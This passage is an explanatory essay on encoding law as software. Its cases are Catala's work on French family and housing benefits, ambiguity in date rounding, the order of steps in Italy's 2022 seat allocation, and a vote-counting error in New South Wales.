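Merigoux and colleagues tested this on 18 graduate law students in Paris who had never programmed. The students heard a half-hour talk about the project and a 15-minute briefing on section 121, then had 10 minutes to read the code for subsection (a) and fill in a questionnaire. After a 15-minute Q&A with the language's designers, they filled it in again. One question asked whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required and nothing more. The designers had planted an error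 in the code by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least".

In the second round, seven students said they could certify the code, but only two of them had spotted the error. The other five were willing to vouch for code with a serious mistake in it. Merigoux and colleagues call the result very encouraging after a two-hour session, and for beginners it may be. The study's designers acknowledge that it was small and informal. The students were French and had little reason to know US tax law, so experienced tax lawyers would presumably do better. Even so, readers can easily overlook a reversed comparison that a test case or two could catch, so reading the code should not be the only check.

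COHUBICOL raises a different concern in its review of Catala, that the people writing the code usually have no legal authority to decide what the law means. It also doubts that code can be equivalent to a law whose meaning comes from more than one document. Section 121 supports this doubt, since the length of a year and the overlap question both depend on a regulation. The Catala project partly addresses the objection by instructing encoders to gather the relevant laws, executive orders and previous cases before they start.

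### A missing rule for overseas families

Merigoux and colleagues also encoded all of French family benefits, which the state pays to households according to the number of dependent children. The rules are in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program counts the eligible children, calculates a base amount from income and location, and adjusts it if the parents share custody or social services have charge of a child. Further rules cover children exactly at the age limit and households just over an income threshold. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

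The team compared their program's results with those of the state's official online simulator and found no differences. The simulator did not offer the case of a child in the custody of social services, so they read the 365-line Python file for family benefits in its source code, which was public as part of OpenFisca, an open-source project for coding tax and benefit rules. The file left out a rule in article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, which exempts families with a single child in France's overseas territories from the income cap on family benefits. OpenFisca applied the cap to these families until the team reported the error and its maintainers corrected the code.

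This was a bug in OpenFisca, not an ambiguity in the law, because the code left out the exception that Article L755-12 makes. It is easy to confuse the two because the paper opens by attributing faulty software to ambiguous prose and then presents this bug as its main practical discovery. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) accurately describes the bug as an omitted rule. Merigoux and colleagues report no ambiguity in the 27 articles themselves.

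They found the bug, a missing rule, by reading someone else's code after encoding every article themselves. Comparing the two programs' results had not revealed it, presumably because none of their test households had one child, lived overseas and earned more than the cap. A solver that compared the programs could have produced such a household directly, if someone had first translated both into a form it could handle.

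### Use by the French state

French administrations have started to use Catala, but the evidence up to late 2026 shows development work rather than everyday use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) reports that the French public finance administration (DGFiP) has used the language to code parts of the country's tax law, and that most rules-as-code projects around the world are still pilots. The DGFiP has a repository for an income tax project called "IR Catala", but the repository does not show how much of the income tax the project covers or whether the DGFiP uses the code to calculate anyone's tax.

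Catala is easy to confuse with Mlang, which came from an earlier, separate project to modernize French income tax software. Mlang is a new compiler for M, the in-house language in which the DGFiP had written its tax rules since 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2021) reported in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* that the DGFiP was moving its production system to Mlang.

Any replacement would have to take over a lot of old code. According to Merigoux in 2022, the DGFiP's main income tax program had about 100,000 lines, and the national family benefits fund's software had 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Merigoux's team encoded only one of the many benefits the fund pays, so their 1,500 lines of Catala are not directly comparable with the fund's code.

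Catala is still under development. The French state's inventory of public code, code.gouv.fr, recorded changes to the compiler in March 2026, and the version 1.1.0 release notes describe Catala as a research project with an unstable compiler. Language models can also write Catala. In an experiment cited in *Closing the Loop* (2026), 88.8 percent of GPT-4.1's code for French tax law was syntactically valid, but such code can still implement the law incorrectly.

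The official Catala handbook recommends Catala to agencies that have to cover every situation in a tax or benefit law, and urges caution about automating any other kind of law. It assigns lawyers to bridge the "ambiguity gap" between a legal text and a program. The DGFiP's staff can track that work with labels in their repository. Some labels mark an item as requiring legal interpretation or as the subject of ongoing legal research. Others show that a lawyer and a programmer have worked on the item together, that the DGFiP has approved the interpretation, or that the solution is in the code. If staff use the labels consistently, a programmer who inherits the code can see which questions the law left open and whether anyone with authority approved the answers.

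## French housing benefits and dates that do not exist

After family benefits, Merigoux applied Catala to French housing benefits, which are much harder to calculate. The state pays about 18 billion euros a year to more than 5.5 million recipients, an average of roughly 270 euros a month each. Reforms have accumulated since 1945, and the rules now contain six modes of calculation, four formulas and many exceptions.

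Merigoux worked with Marie Alauzen, who studies the sociology of the state, and Lilya Slimani, a colleague at the research institute Inria. They wanted to compare the official software with the law. The national family benefits fund (CNAF) calculates the benefits with Cristal, a COBOL program from around 1997, and a newer program in a proprietary Oracle language. *Règles, calcul et politique*, their slides (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022), explains that Cristal's code was public but unreadable, and that CNAF had not published the Oracle code. So the three researchers rebuilt the calculation from the law.

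The team collected 106 pages of legal texts. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours coding together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The result was 7,000 lines of code, or about 20,000 including the text of the law. Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that few earlier projects had tried to replicate a program that an administration was already using. Most had coded laws that nobody was applying automatically, so they had no choices by official programmers to examine.

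The legal texts contained mistakes. One executive order gave an amount as 459 euros instead of 59.47 euros and left out a table of parameters. The team reported both problems, and an order of July 29, 2022 corrected them. The wrong amount was an error rather than an ambiguity, because "459 euros" has only one reading. If Cristal used the correct figure, its programmers must have got it from a source other than the published order.

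The rebuilt program also applies two incompatible rules to claimants who share a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had noticed this conflict by hand before Goutagny and colleagues found it with their automatic search. *Implémentation de texte législatif* (2022), the document that interleaves the law with the code, stores "the dwelling is a room" and "flatshare" as separate yes-or-no facts, so both can be true of the same claimant. To test their search, Goutagny and colleagues planted 20 faults in the program by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. The search found all 20, taking about half a second each on average.

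### Choices that show up in the forms

*Rules, Computation and Politics* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2023) identifies three kinds of small choice that developers had made without anyone noticing: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". The researchers could not read the official code, so they looked for traces of some of the programmers' choices in the application forms.

One form asks for the date on which a child was conceived. This is medical information, and Merigoux and colleagues think the programmers probably asked for it because it made the calculation easier. The question seems to be a case of imprecision, since few parents know the exact date and any calculation based on it relies on their guess.

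Another example is a simplification of the applicant's family situation that Merigoux and colleagues thought could confuse people. An applicant whose household matches none of the options has to pick the nearest one, in effect interpreting the law herself, probably without knowing it.

The last example involves the boundary between two housing benefits, APL and AL. In one borderline case the outcome favors the claimant, but it may have gone unnoticed. This looks like invisibilization. If a form doesn't collect the facts that trigger a favorable rule, the applicant has no way to learn that the rule exists.

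Merigoux and colleagues describe these examples with words like "probably" and "possibly", and they were right to be cautious. A form shows which facts the program collects but not what it does with them. An unnoticed choice also doesn't prove that the law was ambiguous, because a form that leaves out a favorable case may just have a bug.

### The frontier of automation

The team also held four interviews with a total of ten officials from the government departments responsible for housing, the budget and social security, which supervise CNAF. CNAF's own IT managers gave few responses, so most of what the team learned about the division of work comes from the people who write the rules.

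State public works engineers in the housing ministry, not lawyers, draft the regulations on calculating the benefits. These regulations resemble technical standards more than political decisions. The engineers hand them to CNAF, whose programmers turn them into code. The team calls the line between these two groups the "frontier of automation".

The ministry writes the rules that CNAF implements, and it rewrites a rule if CNAF replies that it cannot implement it. The supervising departments have no access to CNAF's source code and lack the expertise to inspect or replicate it. CNAF itself chooses the targets that they set for improving its software.

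Under this arrangement, a programmer who finds a doubtful sentence is likely to pick a reading without the authority to do so, and the official who has that authority cannot see the choice. *Rules, Computation and Politics* adds that nobody in the administration had an overview of the whole field of law. To give the rule-writers more independence, the team built an online simulator from their Catala code. It covers the borderline cases, explains each step of a calculation and points to the relevant legislation.

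### Eighteen years after February 29

While working on housing benefits, the team also had trouble with dates. Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) studied the general problem in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*. Adding days to a date is never ambiguous, because every day has a next day. But months and years vary in length, so adding them can produce a date that does not exist.

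Someone born on February 29, 2004 should turn 18 on February 29, 2022, but 2022 was not a leap year. A program can deal with the missing date in three ways:

- Rounding down gives the last day of the same month, February 28, 2022.
- Rounding up gives the first day of the next month, March 1, 2022.
- Refusing to round stops the calculation with an error.

Monat and colleagues call a date expression ambiguous if and only if it produces an error when rounding is disabled. Equivalently, it is ambiguous when rounding up and rounding down give different dates. "February 29, 2004 plus 18 years" is ambiguous, while "February 29, 2004 plus 20 years" is not, because 2024 was a leap year.

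On February 28, 2022, this person is 18 if the program rounds down and still 17 if it rounds up. Rounding up therefore delays by one day both the start of a benefit that begins at 18 and the end of a benefit for children under 18.

A single day can matter much more under the surviving-spouse rule in section 121, which applies to a sale "not later than 2 years after the date of death". Suppose a man died on February 29, 2004 and his widow sold their house on March 1, 2006 at a gain of $500,000. If she meets the other conditions, rounding the nonexistent February 29, 2006 up to March 1 exempts the whole gain. Rounding down to February 28 makes the sale a day late, so the exemption is capped at $250,000 and she owes tax on the other half.

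Some laws specify how to round a date that does not exist, so an ambiguous date expression does not always make the law ambiguous. Article 641 of the French civil procedure code rounds procedural deadlines down. An act of the European Communities treats a month as 30 days, while the Indian Supreme Court held that, for customs purposes, the length of a month varies. Such rules often apply only within a narrow field, so a programmer cannot adopt the French procedural rule for housing benefits merely because it is the only one available.

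Courts can be strict about deadlines even when the mistake is their own. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a US court had given Bowles 17 days to file an appeal when the rules allowed only 14. He relied on the court's date, filed after the fourteenth day and lost his right to appeal. The case shows that an error of a few days can end an appeal, although this error was a miscalculation rather than an ambiguity, since the law clearly set the limit at 14 days.

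### When the order of steps matters

Rounding also undermines some familiar rules of arithmetic. With ordinary numbers, adding one and then another one is the same as adding two. But if a contract allows two one-month extensions of a deadline on March 31, the result depends on how the program adds them:

| Calculation | Rounding down | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|
| Add one month, then another month | May 30 | June 1 |
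| Add two months at once | May 31 | May 31 |

Adding the first month gives April 31, which does not exist, so the program has to round the date before adding the second. A programmer who simplified "1 month + 1 month" to "2 months" would change the deadline.

The order of adding days and months matters too. With rounding down, adding a day and then a month to March 30 gives April 30, while adding the month first gives May 1. Monat and colleagues use March 31 for this example, but from that date both orders give May 1.

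To make such calculations predictable, they defined a standard order in which the program adds the years, then the months, rounds once if necessary, and adds the days last. They used a proof assistant to verify several properties of this method. One is that adding the same period to two dates never reverses their order, provided the program always rounds in the same direction.

### How common software rounds

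Monat and colleagues also tested widely used software. Under the conventions they found, the 18th birthday and a simpler example come out as follows:

| Software | February 29, 2004 plus 18 years | January 31, 2023 plus 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Java's `java.time` | February 28, 2022 | February 28, 2023 |
| Python's `dateutil` | February 28, 2022 | February 28, 2023 |
| Spreadsheet function `EDATE` | February 28, 2022 | February 28, 2023 |
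| Unix `date` tool (GNU version) | March 1, 2022 | March 3, 2023 |
| New Catala date library, by default | error | error |

Java's documentation describes its rounding, but neither Java nor `EDATE` indicates when it has rounded a date. The Unix tool prints a warning only in debug mode, where it recommends using the 15th of the month for such calculations. That avoids the problem, but it doesn't help when the calculation has to start from a claimant's actual birthday.

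To add one month to January 31, the Unix tool treats "February 31" as three days after February 28 and gives March 3, rather than rounding up to March 1. But when it adds one month to February 1, it gives March 1. The later starting date therefore produces the earlier deadline, which would be hard to justify to someone who missed it.

Two functions in the same spreadsheet can give inconsistent results. For a child born on February 29, 2004, `EDATE` puts the 18th birthday on February 28, 2022, but `DATEDIF`, which counts the full years between two dates, returns 17 on that day and 18 only from March 1. If an office used `EDATE` to schedule the end of a child benefit and `DATEDIF` to check the child's age, the benefit would be scheduled to end on a day when the spreadsheet still listed the child as 17.

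Catala had the same problem because its original date library behaved like the Unix tool. A program that a programmer and a lawyer wrote together could therefore contain a rounding choice that neither had made. The new library stops with an error unless the encoder specifies a rounding direction for the scope. Monat and colleagues recommend that encoders justify the direction with a legal reference or an interpretation. They argue that choosing it arbitrarily amounts to interpreting the law and could expose an administration to a challenge in court.

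### Running a program under both roundings

Refusing to round is a sensible default during development. In production, however, the error would appear only when a claimant whose birthday triggers it applied. Monat and colleagues wanted to find such cases beforehand with static analysis, which examines code without running it on particular inputs.

The idea is to compare two runs of the program on the same facts, one that always rounds up and one that always rounds down. If the results can never differ, the computation is "rounding-insensitive" and nobody needs to settle the legal question. Many ambiguous dates are harmless for this reason. Suppose a rule depends on whether one month after some event falls on or before March 15, 2023. Rounding can only move the date between the end of one month and the start of the next, so it never moves the date across the 15th.

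Other calculations make the difference larger. One condition in the housing benefits program compares the current date with the first day of the month in which a child turns two. For a child born on February 29, 2024, the two runs on February 10, 2026 look like this:

| Step | Rounding down | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|
| Add two years to the birthday | February 28, 2026 | March 1, 2026 |
| Go to the first day of that month | February 1, 2026 | March 1, 2026 |
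| Is February 10, 2026 earlier? | no | yes |

The second birthday moves by one day, but the cutoff moves by a month. Every day in February 2026 is a distinguishing case.

The analysis covers all dates at once instead of trying them one by one. It represents a date as three whole numbers, for the year, month and day, and tracks what must be true of each. When the program adds two years to an unknown birthday, the analysis considers two cases. Either the birthday is February 29 and the new year is not a leap year, or no rounding is necessary. It then follows both cases through the rest of the program with each way of rounding and compares the results.

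If the results might differ, the tool prints hints about when they would. For the child's second birthday, it reports a birth on February 29 and a current date in February two years later. A programmer can take these hints directly to a legal department. When Monat and colleagues restricted the birthday to days before the 28th, the tool proved that the rounding no longer mattered.

The analysis is designed never to miss a difference between the two runs. It can raise false alarms, though Monat and colleagues encountered none in the housing program. They used a proof assistant to prove the analysis's key theorems about dates, but not the analysis as a whole.

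Most methods for finding ambiguity need a second encoder to supply a second reading. This tool needs only one formalization because it produces the second reading by changing the rounding. However, it finds only the kind of ambiguity its designers had in mind. It would miss the two readings of "owned and used" in section 121, which have nothing to do with rounding.

Even with dates, two runs do not cover every possibility, because two provisions might round in opposite directions. Suppose the question is whether one month after January 31, 2023 is earlier than one month after January 30. The answer is no if both dates round down to February 28 or both round up to March 1. But if the first rounds down and the second rounds up, the answer is yes, which neither run would produce.

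### What the analysis found

When Monat and colleagues ran the tool on the housing benefits program, it automatically found problems in two date computations, one of which calculates the child's second birthday.

The tool could examine only one scope at a time, but some comparisons used a length of time defined in another scope. The team copied those lengths in by hand and found 16 more comparisons that depended on the rounding. Ten of these could cause trouble only if the current date was before 2023, and the tool proved them safe once the team restricted it to 2023 and later. The other six could still affect new claims. The tool analyzed each extracted piece of code in under three seconds.

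The team had already handled several other checks of a person's age. The articles of the housing and social security codes refer to an age, but the program receives a date of birth, so the encoder has to decide when a birthday falls. A caseworker who writes "18" on a file makes the same decision without seeing any arithmetic. The team moved these checks into a single scope that rounds up, and tried to contact the agencies that run the official system to ask how they handle the question.

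The published version of that scope has a reversed comparison. It should check whether someone's age is at most a given limit, but it tests whether the birthday plus the limit is on or before the current date, so a six-year-old fails a limit of 18 and a 40-year-old passes. The paper's explanation fits the opposite comparison, so this is probably a slip in preparing the example. The Catala team had planted a similar error for law students to find. The rounding analysis would not catch this mistake, because a reversed comparison can give the same wrong result under both roundings.

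### Deciding in the claimant's favor

Monat and colleagues suggest that the program calculate the benefit under both roundings and use whichever result is better for the claimant, rather than always rounding up. They say this would fit a general principle of French social security law, and they planned to explore it in future work.

Varying the rounding direction has an advantage over fixing it because neither direction always helps claimants. For someone born on February 29, rounding up moves the 18th birthday to March 1, which helps if a benefit ends at 18 but hurts if it starts then.

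An agency would still have to decide how much of the calculation to repeat with each rounding. If the program used the more favorable rounding for each comparison separately, it could treat the same teenager as 17 for her parents' benefit and 18 for her own on the same day. Running the whole calculation once with each rounding and paying the higher total would give her a single age within each run. That works for a single household's claim, but not when parents and child apply separately and each would gain from a different birthday.

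The principle also works only when the law is meant to favor one party. If a landlord and a tenant disagree over a notice period that ends on "February 29", a result that is better for one is worse for the other, so the contract has to specify how to round the date. Paying the better amount also doesn't settle what the law means, so a program that does this should record each case in which the two results differed. The agency could then see how often the question arises and decide whether to ask for a clearer rule.

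Rounding leap-day birthdays in recipients' favor would cost little. About one person in 1,461 is born on February 29, so the rounding would affect fewer than 4,000 of the 5.5 million recipients, and each of them only around certain birthdays.

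## The Italian electoral law run on the votes of 2022

Under the electoral law that Italy used in 2022, the order of the steps in the seat calculation can change who sits in parliament, just as the order of the steps in a date calculation can move a deadline by a day. Silvia Crafa of the University of Padua noticed this when she rewrote one paragraph of the law as an algorithm. *Algorithmic Thinking for the Legal Writing* (Crafa, 2024) describes three procedures that fit the paragraph. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, ran all three on the real 2022 votes and named the deputies who would gain or lose a seat.

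### Whole seats and leftover seats

The Chamber of Deputies, Italy's lower house, has 400 members, and 245 of them win their seats by proportional representation in 27 constituencies. A national office first divides the 245 seats among the parties according to their national vote, counting each coalition as a single party. In 2022 the center-right coalition was entitled to 114 seats, the center-left to 68, the Five Star Movement to 41, Azione–Italia Viva to 21 and a linguistic-minority list to 1.

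Article 83(1)(h) sets out how the office spreads these seats across the constituencies. Sardinia had seven to fill. The office adds up the votes of the qualifying parties there, divides by seven and drops the fraction, which gives a quotient of 89,075 votes per seat. It then divides each party's votes by that quotient:

| Party in Sardinia | Votes divided by quotient | Whole seats | Decimal part |
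|---|---|---|---|
| Center-right | 2.9611 | 2 | 0.9611 |
| Center-left | 2.0062 | 2 | 0.0062 |
| Five Star Movement | 1.6781 | 1 | 0.6781 |
| Azione–Italia Viva | 0.3547 | 0 | 0.3547 |

The whole numbers fill five of the seven seats. The two leftover seats go to the parties with the largest decimal parts, here the center-right and Five Star.

Each constituency has a fixed number of seats and each party has a fixed national total, but rounding constituency by constituency will rarely satisfy both. The paragraph has two remedies. When handing out leftover seats, the office must exclude any party that has "already" received its national total. At the end, if a party still has too many seats, the office takes back the seats that party won with the smallest decimal parts and gives them to parties that have too few, in the same constituency where possible.

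But "already" refers to a moment in the count, and the paragraph does not specify which one.

### Two constituencies, two orders

Suppose the constituencies of North and South have one leftover seat each, and parties P and Q each need one more seat to reach their national totals. Their decimal parts are:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| South | 0.9 | 0.2 |

In a real constituency the decimal parts add up to roughly the number of leftover seats, so these figures are unrealistic, but only their ranking matters here.

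If the office starts in North, P takes the seat there with 0.8 and reaches its total. The office then has to skip P in South, so Q wins that seat with 0.2. If the office starts in South, P wins there with 0.9 and Q takes North with 0.7. Both parties get the right number of seats either way, so the national totals don't show the difference. But the order changes who is elected, because Q's candidate in North gets a seat only if the office starts in South.

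Crafa's three procedures differ in when the office applies the exclusion. Coppola calls them A, B and C:

```
A:  for each constituency:
        assign whole seats
        assign leftover seats, skipping any party
            that has its national total by now
    move surplus seats

B:  for each constituency:
        assign whole seats
    for each constituency:
        assign leftover seats, skipping any party
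            that has its national total by now

C:  for each constituency:
        assign whole seats
    list the parties that have their national totals
    for each constituency:
        assign leftover seats, skipping only listed parties
    move surplus seats
```

With only leftover seats to hand out, A and B treat North and South identically. Under C, however, neither party has reached its total when the office draws up the list, so P wins both seats, one too many. The office takes back P's seat in North, which P won with the smaller decimal part, and gives it to Q. P ends up with the seat in South and Q with the seat in North, whichever constituency the office deals with first.

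Crafa considers A the most natural reading, because the paragraph describes a series of steps for a constituency and it is obvious to finish one constituency before starting the next. An earlier electoral law, the Mattarella law of 1993, used B. It told the office to go from the least populated constituency to the most populated, which removes the doubt about order. Officials appear to use C in practice.

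### Matching the official result

Crafa had worked with small abstract examples, but Coppola wrote a program of about 1,170 lines that takes the published votes of each municipality and outputs the names of the elected deputies. It covers 391 of the 400 seats, leaving out the nine that Italians abroad and voters in the Aosta Valley fill under different rules.

Using C, the program reproduced the official national totals exactly and matched 389 of the 391 deputies by name. It matched 243 of the 245 deputies in proportional seats, which are the harder test because the other 146 deputies only had to win the most votes in a single-member district. The two mismatches involve seats that the Chamber's elections committee placed under investigation in July 2025. In Tuscany, the official minutes give two different sets of percentages for one party, and which of two candidates wins depends on which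 set is used. In Puglia, the result depends on a very small difference between decimal parts.

Coppola used language models extensively to write the program and the paper, which makes the comparison with official records more important. Matching names also exposed problems that comparing totals would have missed. Coppola had mistakenly applied a rule from the constituency stage to the next stage, where seats go to smaller local districts, and this put about two dozen seats in the wrong place. The matching also showed that officials depart from the wording of a later article, which tells them to add up the votes of "all the lists". The decimal parts in the minutes only make sense if they left out the lists that had not qualified for seats.

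Correcting a program after seeing the right answers can amount to fitting the program to those answers. Coppola made three such corrections, but he used the minutes to settle them, and they affect only later stages that run identically under A, B and C. The corrections therefore can't have created the differences between the three readings.

The match also supports Crafa's view of what officials do. C and A produce different winners for four seats, and in all four cases the person who entered parliament is the winner under C.

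### How a decimal part of 0.0062 wins a seat

Since the outcome of A depends on the order of the constituencies, Coppola had to choose one before comparing it with C. He used the order of the official worksheets. These are the differences:

| List | Elected under C | Elected under A |
|---|---|---|
| League | Umberto Bossi | Diego Binelli |
| Democratic Party | Sara Ferrari, Maria Stefania Marino | Roberto Rampi, Romina Mura |
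| Greens and Left Alliance | Devis Dori | Pierpaolo Montalto |

At the coalition level, A and C produce the same allocation in the first 25 constituencies and differ in the next, Sardinia. By the time Sardinia's leftover seats are assigned under A, Five Star has 43 seats, two more than its national total, because the exclusion never applies to whole seats. The center-right takes one leftover seat under both readings. Under C, the other goes to Five Star, which has a decimal part of 0.6781. Under A, Five Star and Azione–Italia Viva are both excluded, so the seat goes to the center-left, which has a decimal part of 0.0062.

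That seat brings the center-left to its total of 68. In Trentino-Alto Adige, the last constituency on the worksheets, A therefore skips the center-left, whose decimal part is 0.8562, and gives a seat to the center-right, whose decimal part is 0.0124. Sara Ferrari of the Democratic Party loses her seat, and Diego Binelli of the League gains one. The later transfers that restore every party's national total take a seat in Lombardy from Umberto Bossi, the League's founder.

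The parties' national totals in the municipal data are off from the certified count by up to 0.06 percent. Coppola ran 200 simulations with errors of that size in the votes, and every run produced the same eight names. The differences are stable because they depend on a party reaching a whole number of seats, not on a close race between decimal parts.

Reversing the order of the constituencies under A replaces six deputies with six others and moves a seventh to a different local district. There are about 10^28 possible orders, so Coppola drew 1,000 at random. They produced 560 different outcomes, and only 74 of the orders gave Italy's actual parliament. Roberto Rampi, who has no seat, won one under 707 of the 1,000 orders, while Bossi kept his seat under 386. When Coppola extended the search to 15 million orders, the number of people whose election depended on the order leveled off at 140.

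In 29 percent of the 1,000 orders, A could not fill every seat. In one of these runs, the region of Marche came last with three leftover seats. Five Star and Azione–Italia Viva had already reached their national totals, so only the two big coalitions could take any. A party can use its decimal part only once in each constituency, so each coalition took one seat and the third stayed empty, even though the center-right was still short of its national total. The closing transfers can't fill the empty seat because they only move seats that some party already holds, and the law has no other rule for it. In another 9 percent of orders, the program filled the Chamber but gave one party a seat that belonged to another. The claim that the ambiguity affects only names and places therefore holds for A in the worksheet order and its reverse, but not in general.

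The 29 percent is not the chance of a failed election, because no office would put its constituencies in random order. It would probably follow an official list, but the official lists differ. Trentino-Alto Adige is last in the worksheets but seventh in the table annexed to the law.

### Why C is stable and B is not

Coppola proves that C gives the same result whatever order the constituencies are taken in, provided that there are no ties. The law settles some ties by drawing lots, but there were none in 2022. The proof starts from a party's whole seats in a constituency, which depend only on the votes there. The office draws up the list of excluded parties once, from the sum of all the whole seats, which is the same in any order. Each constituency's leftover seats then depend only on its own decimal parts and on that list. The closing transfers compare surpluses and decimal parts that are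 already fixed.

In 2022 the excluded list was empty, because no party reached its national total on whole seats alone. All 55 leftover seats went to the parties with the largest decimal parts. That left Five Star with three seats too many and the center-right with three too few, so the office moved one seat from Five Star to the center-right in each of three Lombard constituencies.

Under B, the office counts every whole seat before it hands out any leftover ones, so parties reach their totals earlier in the second round and the office runs out of eligible parties. In the worksheet order, this happens in eastern Sicily and Sardinia. In both places, the center-right takes one leftover seat, every other party already has its total, and the remaining seat stays empty, so the Chamber would have 398 members. B left one to three seats empty in 46 percent of the same 1,000 random orders.

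This contradicts the claim in Crafa's article that B always assigns the expected number of seats and so needs no final check. Crafa's 2023 report, *Sull’indeterminatezza della procedura di attribuzione dei seggi nella legge elettorale italiana*, had already noted that the 1993 law left seats unassigned in the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2001. Officials then gave those seats to the parties that had received too few, in the constituencies where those parties had their largest remainders. The text in force in 2022 has no such rule for this stage.

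### Reading the paragraph one clause at a time

Coppola calls the ambiguity in Article 83(1)(h) "operational" because it comes from how the steps for one constituency fit between the steps for the others. Each word and sentence is clear on its own, so a lawyer who checked the clauses one at a time would find the quotient, the decimal part and the national total defined, and would not notice a problem. To see it, she would have to keep running totals for five parties across 27 constituencies, then repeat the calculation in a different order.

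A programmer runs into the problem much sooner. A loop has to go through the constituencies in some order, and the test for excluded parties has to go either inside the loop or outside it. Crafa reports that thinking about the order of that list was decisive in finding the problem. She found it by writing out the steps, without running anything.

Even people who know the procedure well can miss the difference. In 2020 the Chamber's elections committee published a report reviewing the 2018 count. Its text follows the law almost sentence by sentence and reads like A, but according to Crafa the attached tables follow C. The drafters of the 1993 law, though, must have seen that order mattered, since they prescribed one.

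### Whether a court would accept all three

Coppola accepts that a judge would not necessarily allow every procedure a computer can run, and that officials had settled on C before Crafa wrote about it. He calls a reading "algorithmically admissible" if it carries out exactly the operations in the text, in an order consistent with the text, and decides only what the text leaves open. A court would also consider the rest of the statute, its history, administrative practice and the constitution. For example, the closing check for surplus seats is pointless under B. A reading that leaves seats empty, or lets an arbitrary order decide who wins them, also fits badly with equal votes and a Chamber of fixed size. Coppola thinks a full legal analysis might well conclude that C is the only lawful reading. His narrower claim is that the choice of C would then depend on manuals, practice and tradition,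 because the statute alone does not determine it.

This answer is convincing, but it makes the headline numbers less dramatic. The 560 parliaments measure how much the wording leaves open. They don't cast doubt on who won in 2022, since the official count agrees with C and there is no sign that any office has used A under this law. Crafa leaves the legal force of the three readings to legal scholars, who may find C less secure than it looks. Lawyers are usually reluctant to adopt a reading that gives a sentence no effect, and under C the exclusion sentence had none in 2022. The sentence would still have an effect in an election where some party reached its total on whole seats.

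US tax regulations similarly settled the meaning of "owned and used", but any taxpayer can read those. Crafa found that the Interior Ministry's operating manual for election officials is not public, so a losing candidate would have to work out the rule from old tables. The available documents also leave the order of transfers unclear when a party with surplus seats cannot pass one on within the same constituency. The office could move that seat to another constituency immediately, or it could first make all the same-constituency transfers that other parties' surpluses allow. Both orders fit the text and can produce different results, though the question did not arise at the constituency stage in 2022.

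Crafa proposed a small amendment that would write C into the law. The office would assign all the whole seats first, then share out the leftover seats among parties still short of their totals. *The algorithm as the interface between the law and the code* (Crafa, 2026) describes an Italian regional election for which experts used a written algorithm as a shared reference to resolve gaps in interpretation.

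Parliament has since changed the national system. Sky TG24's *Mattarella ha promulgato la legge elettorale* (2026) reports that the president signed a new electoral law on October 9, 2026, a day after the Chamber's final vote. The system remains proportional, according to Pace's *Legge elettorale, via libera della Camera* (2026), but gives 70 extra Chamber seats to the leading party or coalition if it wins more than 42 percent in both houses. Coppola's figures apply to the old law, and someone would have to repeat the exercise on the new one.

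### A council seat in New South Wales

In Australia, a faulty reading did get into the official software. For *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (2016), Conway, Blom and colleagues wrote their own program from the state electoral commission's specification and used it to recount the 2012 local elections.

Voters in these elections rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and the votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. The software randomly picks which ballot papers to pass on. It seems that only papers from the "last transfer" are meant to be eligible, but the legislation never defines the term precisely. The prose in the commission's specification requires the papers to come from the transfer that took the candidate to the quota, but the pseudocode directly below it can include papers from earlier transfers.

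In the town of Griffith, Paul Rossetto received 83 ballot papers from candidates who had already won, then 99 more when Brian Hopper dropped out, which took him past the quota. Only those 99 papers were eligible for transfer under the prose, but the official count used all 182, as the pseudocode specified. Using the larger pool gave more votes to Alison Balind, who was competing with Rina Mercuri for a seat. Conway and colleagues ran their count a million times and found that Mercuri, who lost, should have had a 91 percent chance of winning. The software had reduced it to about 10 percent.

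An expert had certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company had certified that the software matched the specification. Neither noticed that the specification contradicted itself. Conway and colleagues found the contradiction only after spending days trying to work out why their results differed from the official ones.

The Griffith case is closer to a bug than to a choice between reasonable readings. The commission's earlier software used the narrower pool in 2008, and the commission corrected its program once it heard about the error. Mercuri would have lost about 9 percent of the time even with the narrower pool, so Coppola slightly overstates the case in saying that the software "demonstrably" changed the result. Conway and colleagues are also "not at all certain" that their own count is right, because the legislation and the specification are so unclear.

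Conway and colleagues did find a real ambiguity in the rule for breaking ties. When candidates tie for last place, officials look back at earlier rounds to decide whom to exclude. Suppose three candidates are tied, and in the previous round one had 40 votes and the others had 42 each. Officials could exclude the one with 40, or keep going back to a round in which all three had different totals, where someone else may be last. Legislation in the neighboring Australian Capital Territory literally requires the longer search, but the territory's software sensibly stops at the first round that separates one candidate from the rest. New South Wales has almost the same problem. Conway and colleagues programmed one reasonable reading, and the commission programmed another, which it had not published. Three three-way ties occurred in the state's 2016 local elections, and by Conway and colleagues'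 reckoning, the corrected software excluded the wrong candidate each time. They suspect that nobody had tested the software on a three-way tie.

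## Drafting offices that write code alongside the law

In New South Wales, faulty software counted the votes in an election before anyone noticed the contradiction in its specification. If drafters coded a rule before it took effect, they could fix such a problem by changing a sentence. Rules as code began with this idea in New Zealand in 2018 and spread to Australia, Canada and Jersey. Ideally, policy staff, drafters and programmers write the English and the code together, while both can still change.

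The published accounts contain little evidence that this has happened. Most of the teams practiced on laws already in force, and several say they found gaps or reduced ambiguity but give no example.

### Three weeks in New Zealand

New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab began a three-week exercise called Better Rules in late January 2018. The core team included two legislative drafters, three business-rules specialists from the tax department, a policy analyst, a service designer and a programmer on loan from a private company. NZ Digital Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) says they split into two groups, each working on an existing act with known problems. They wanted to test the method, not to propose amendments.

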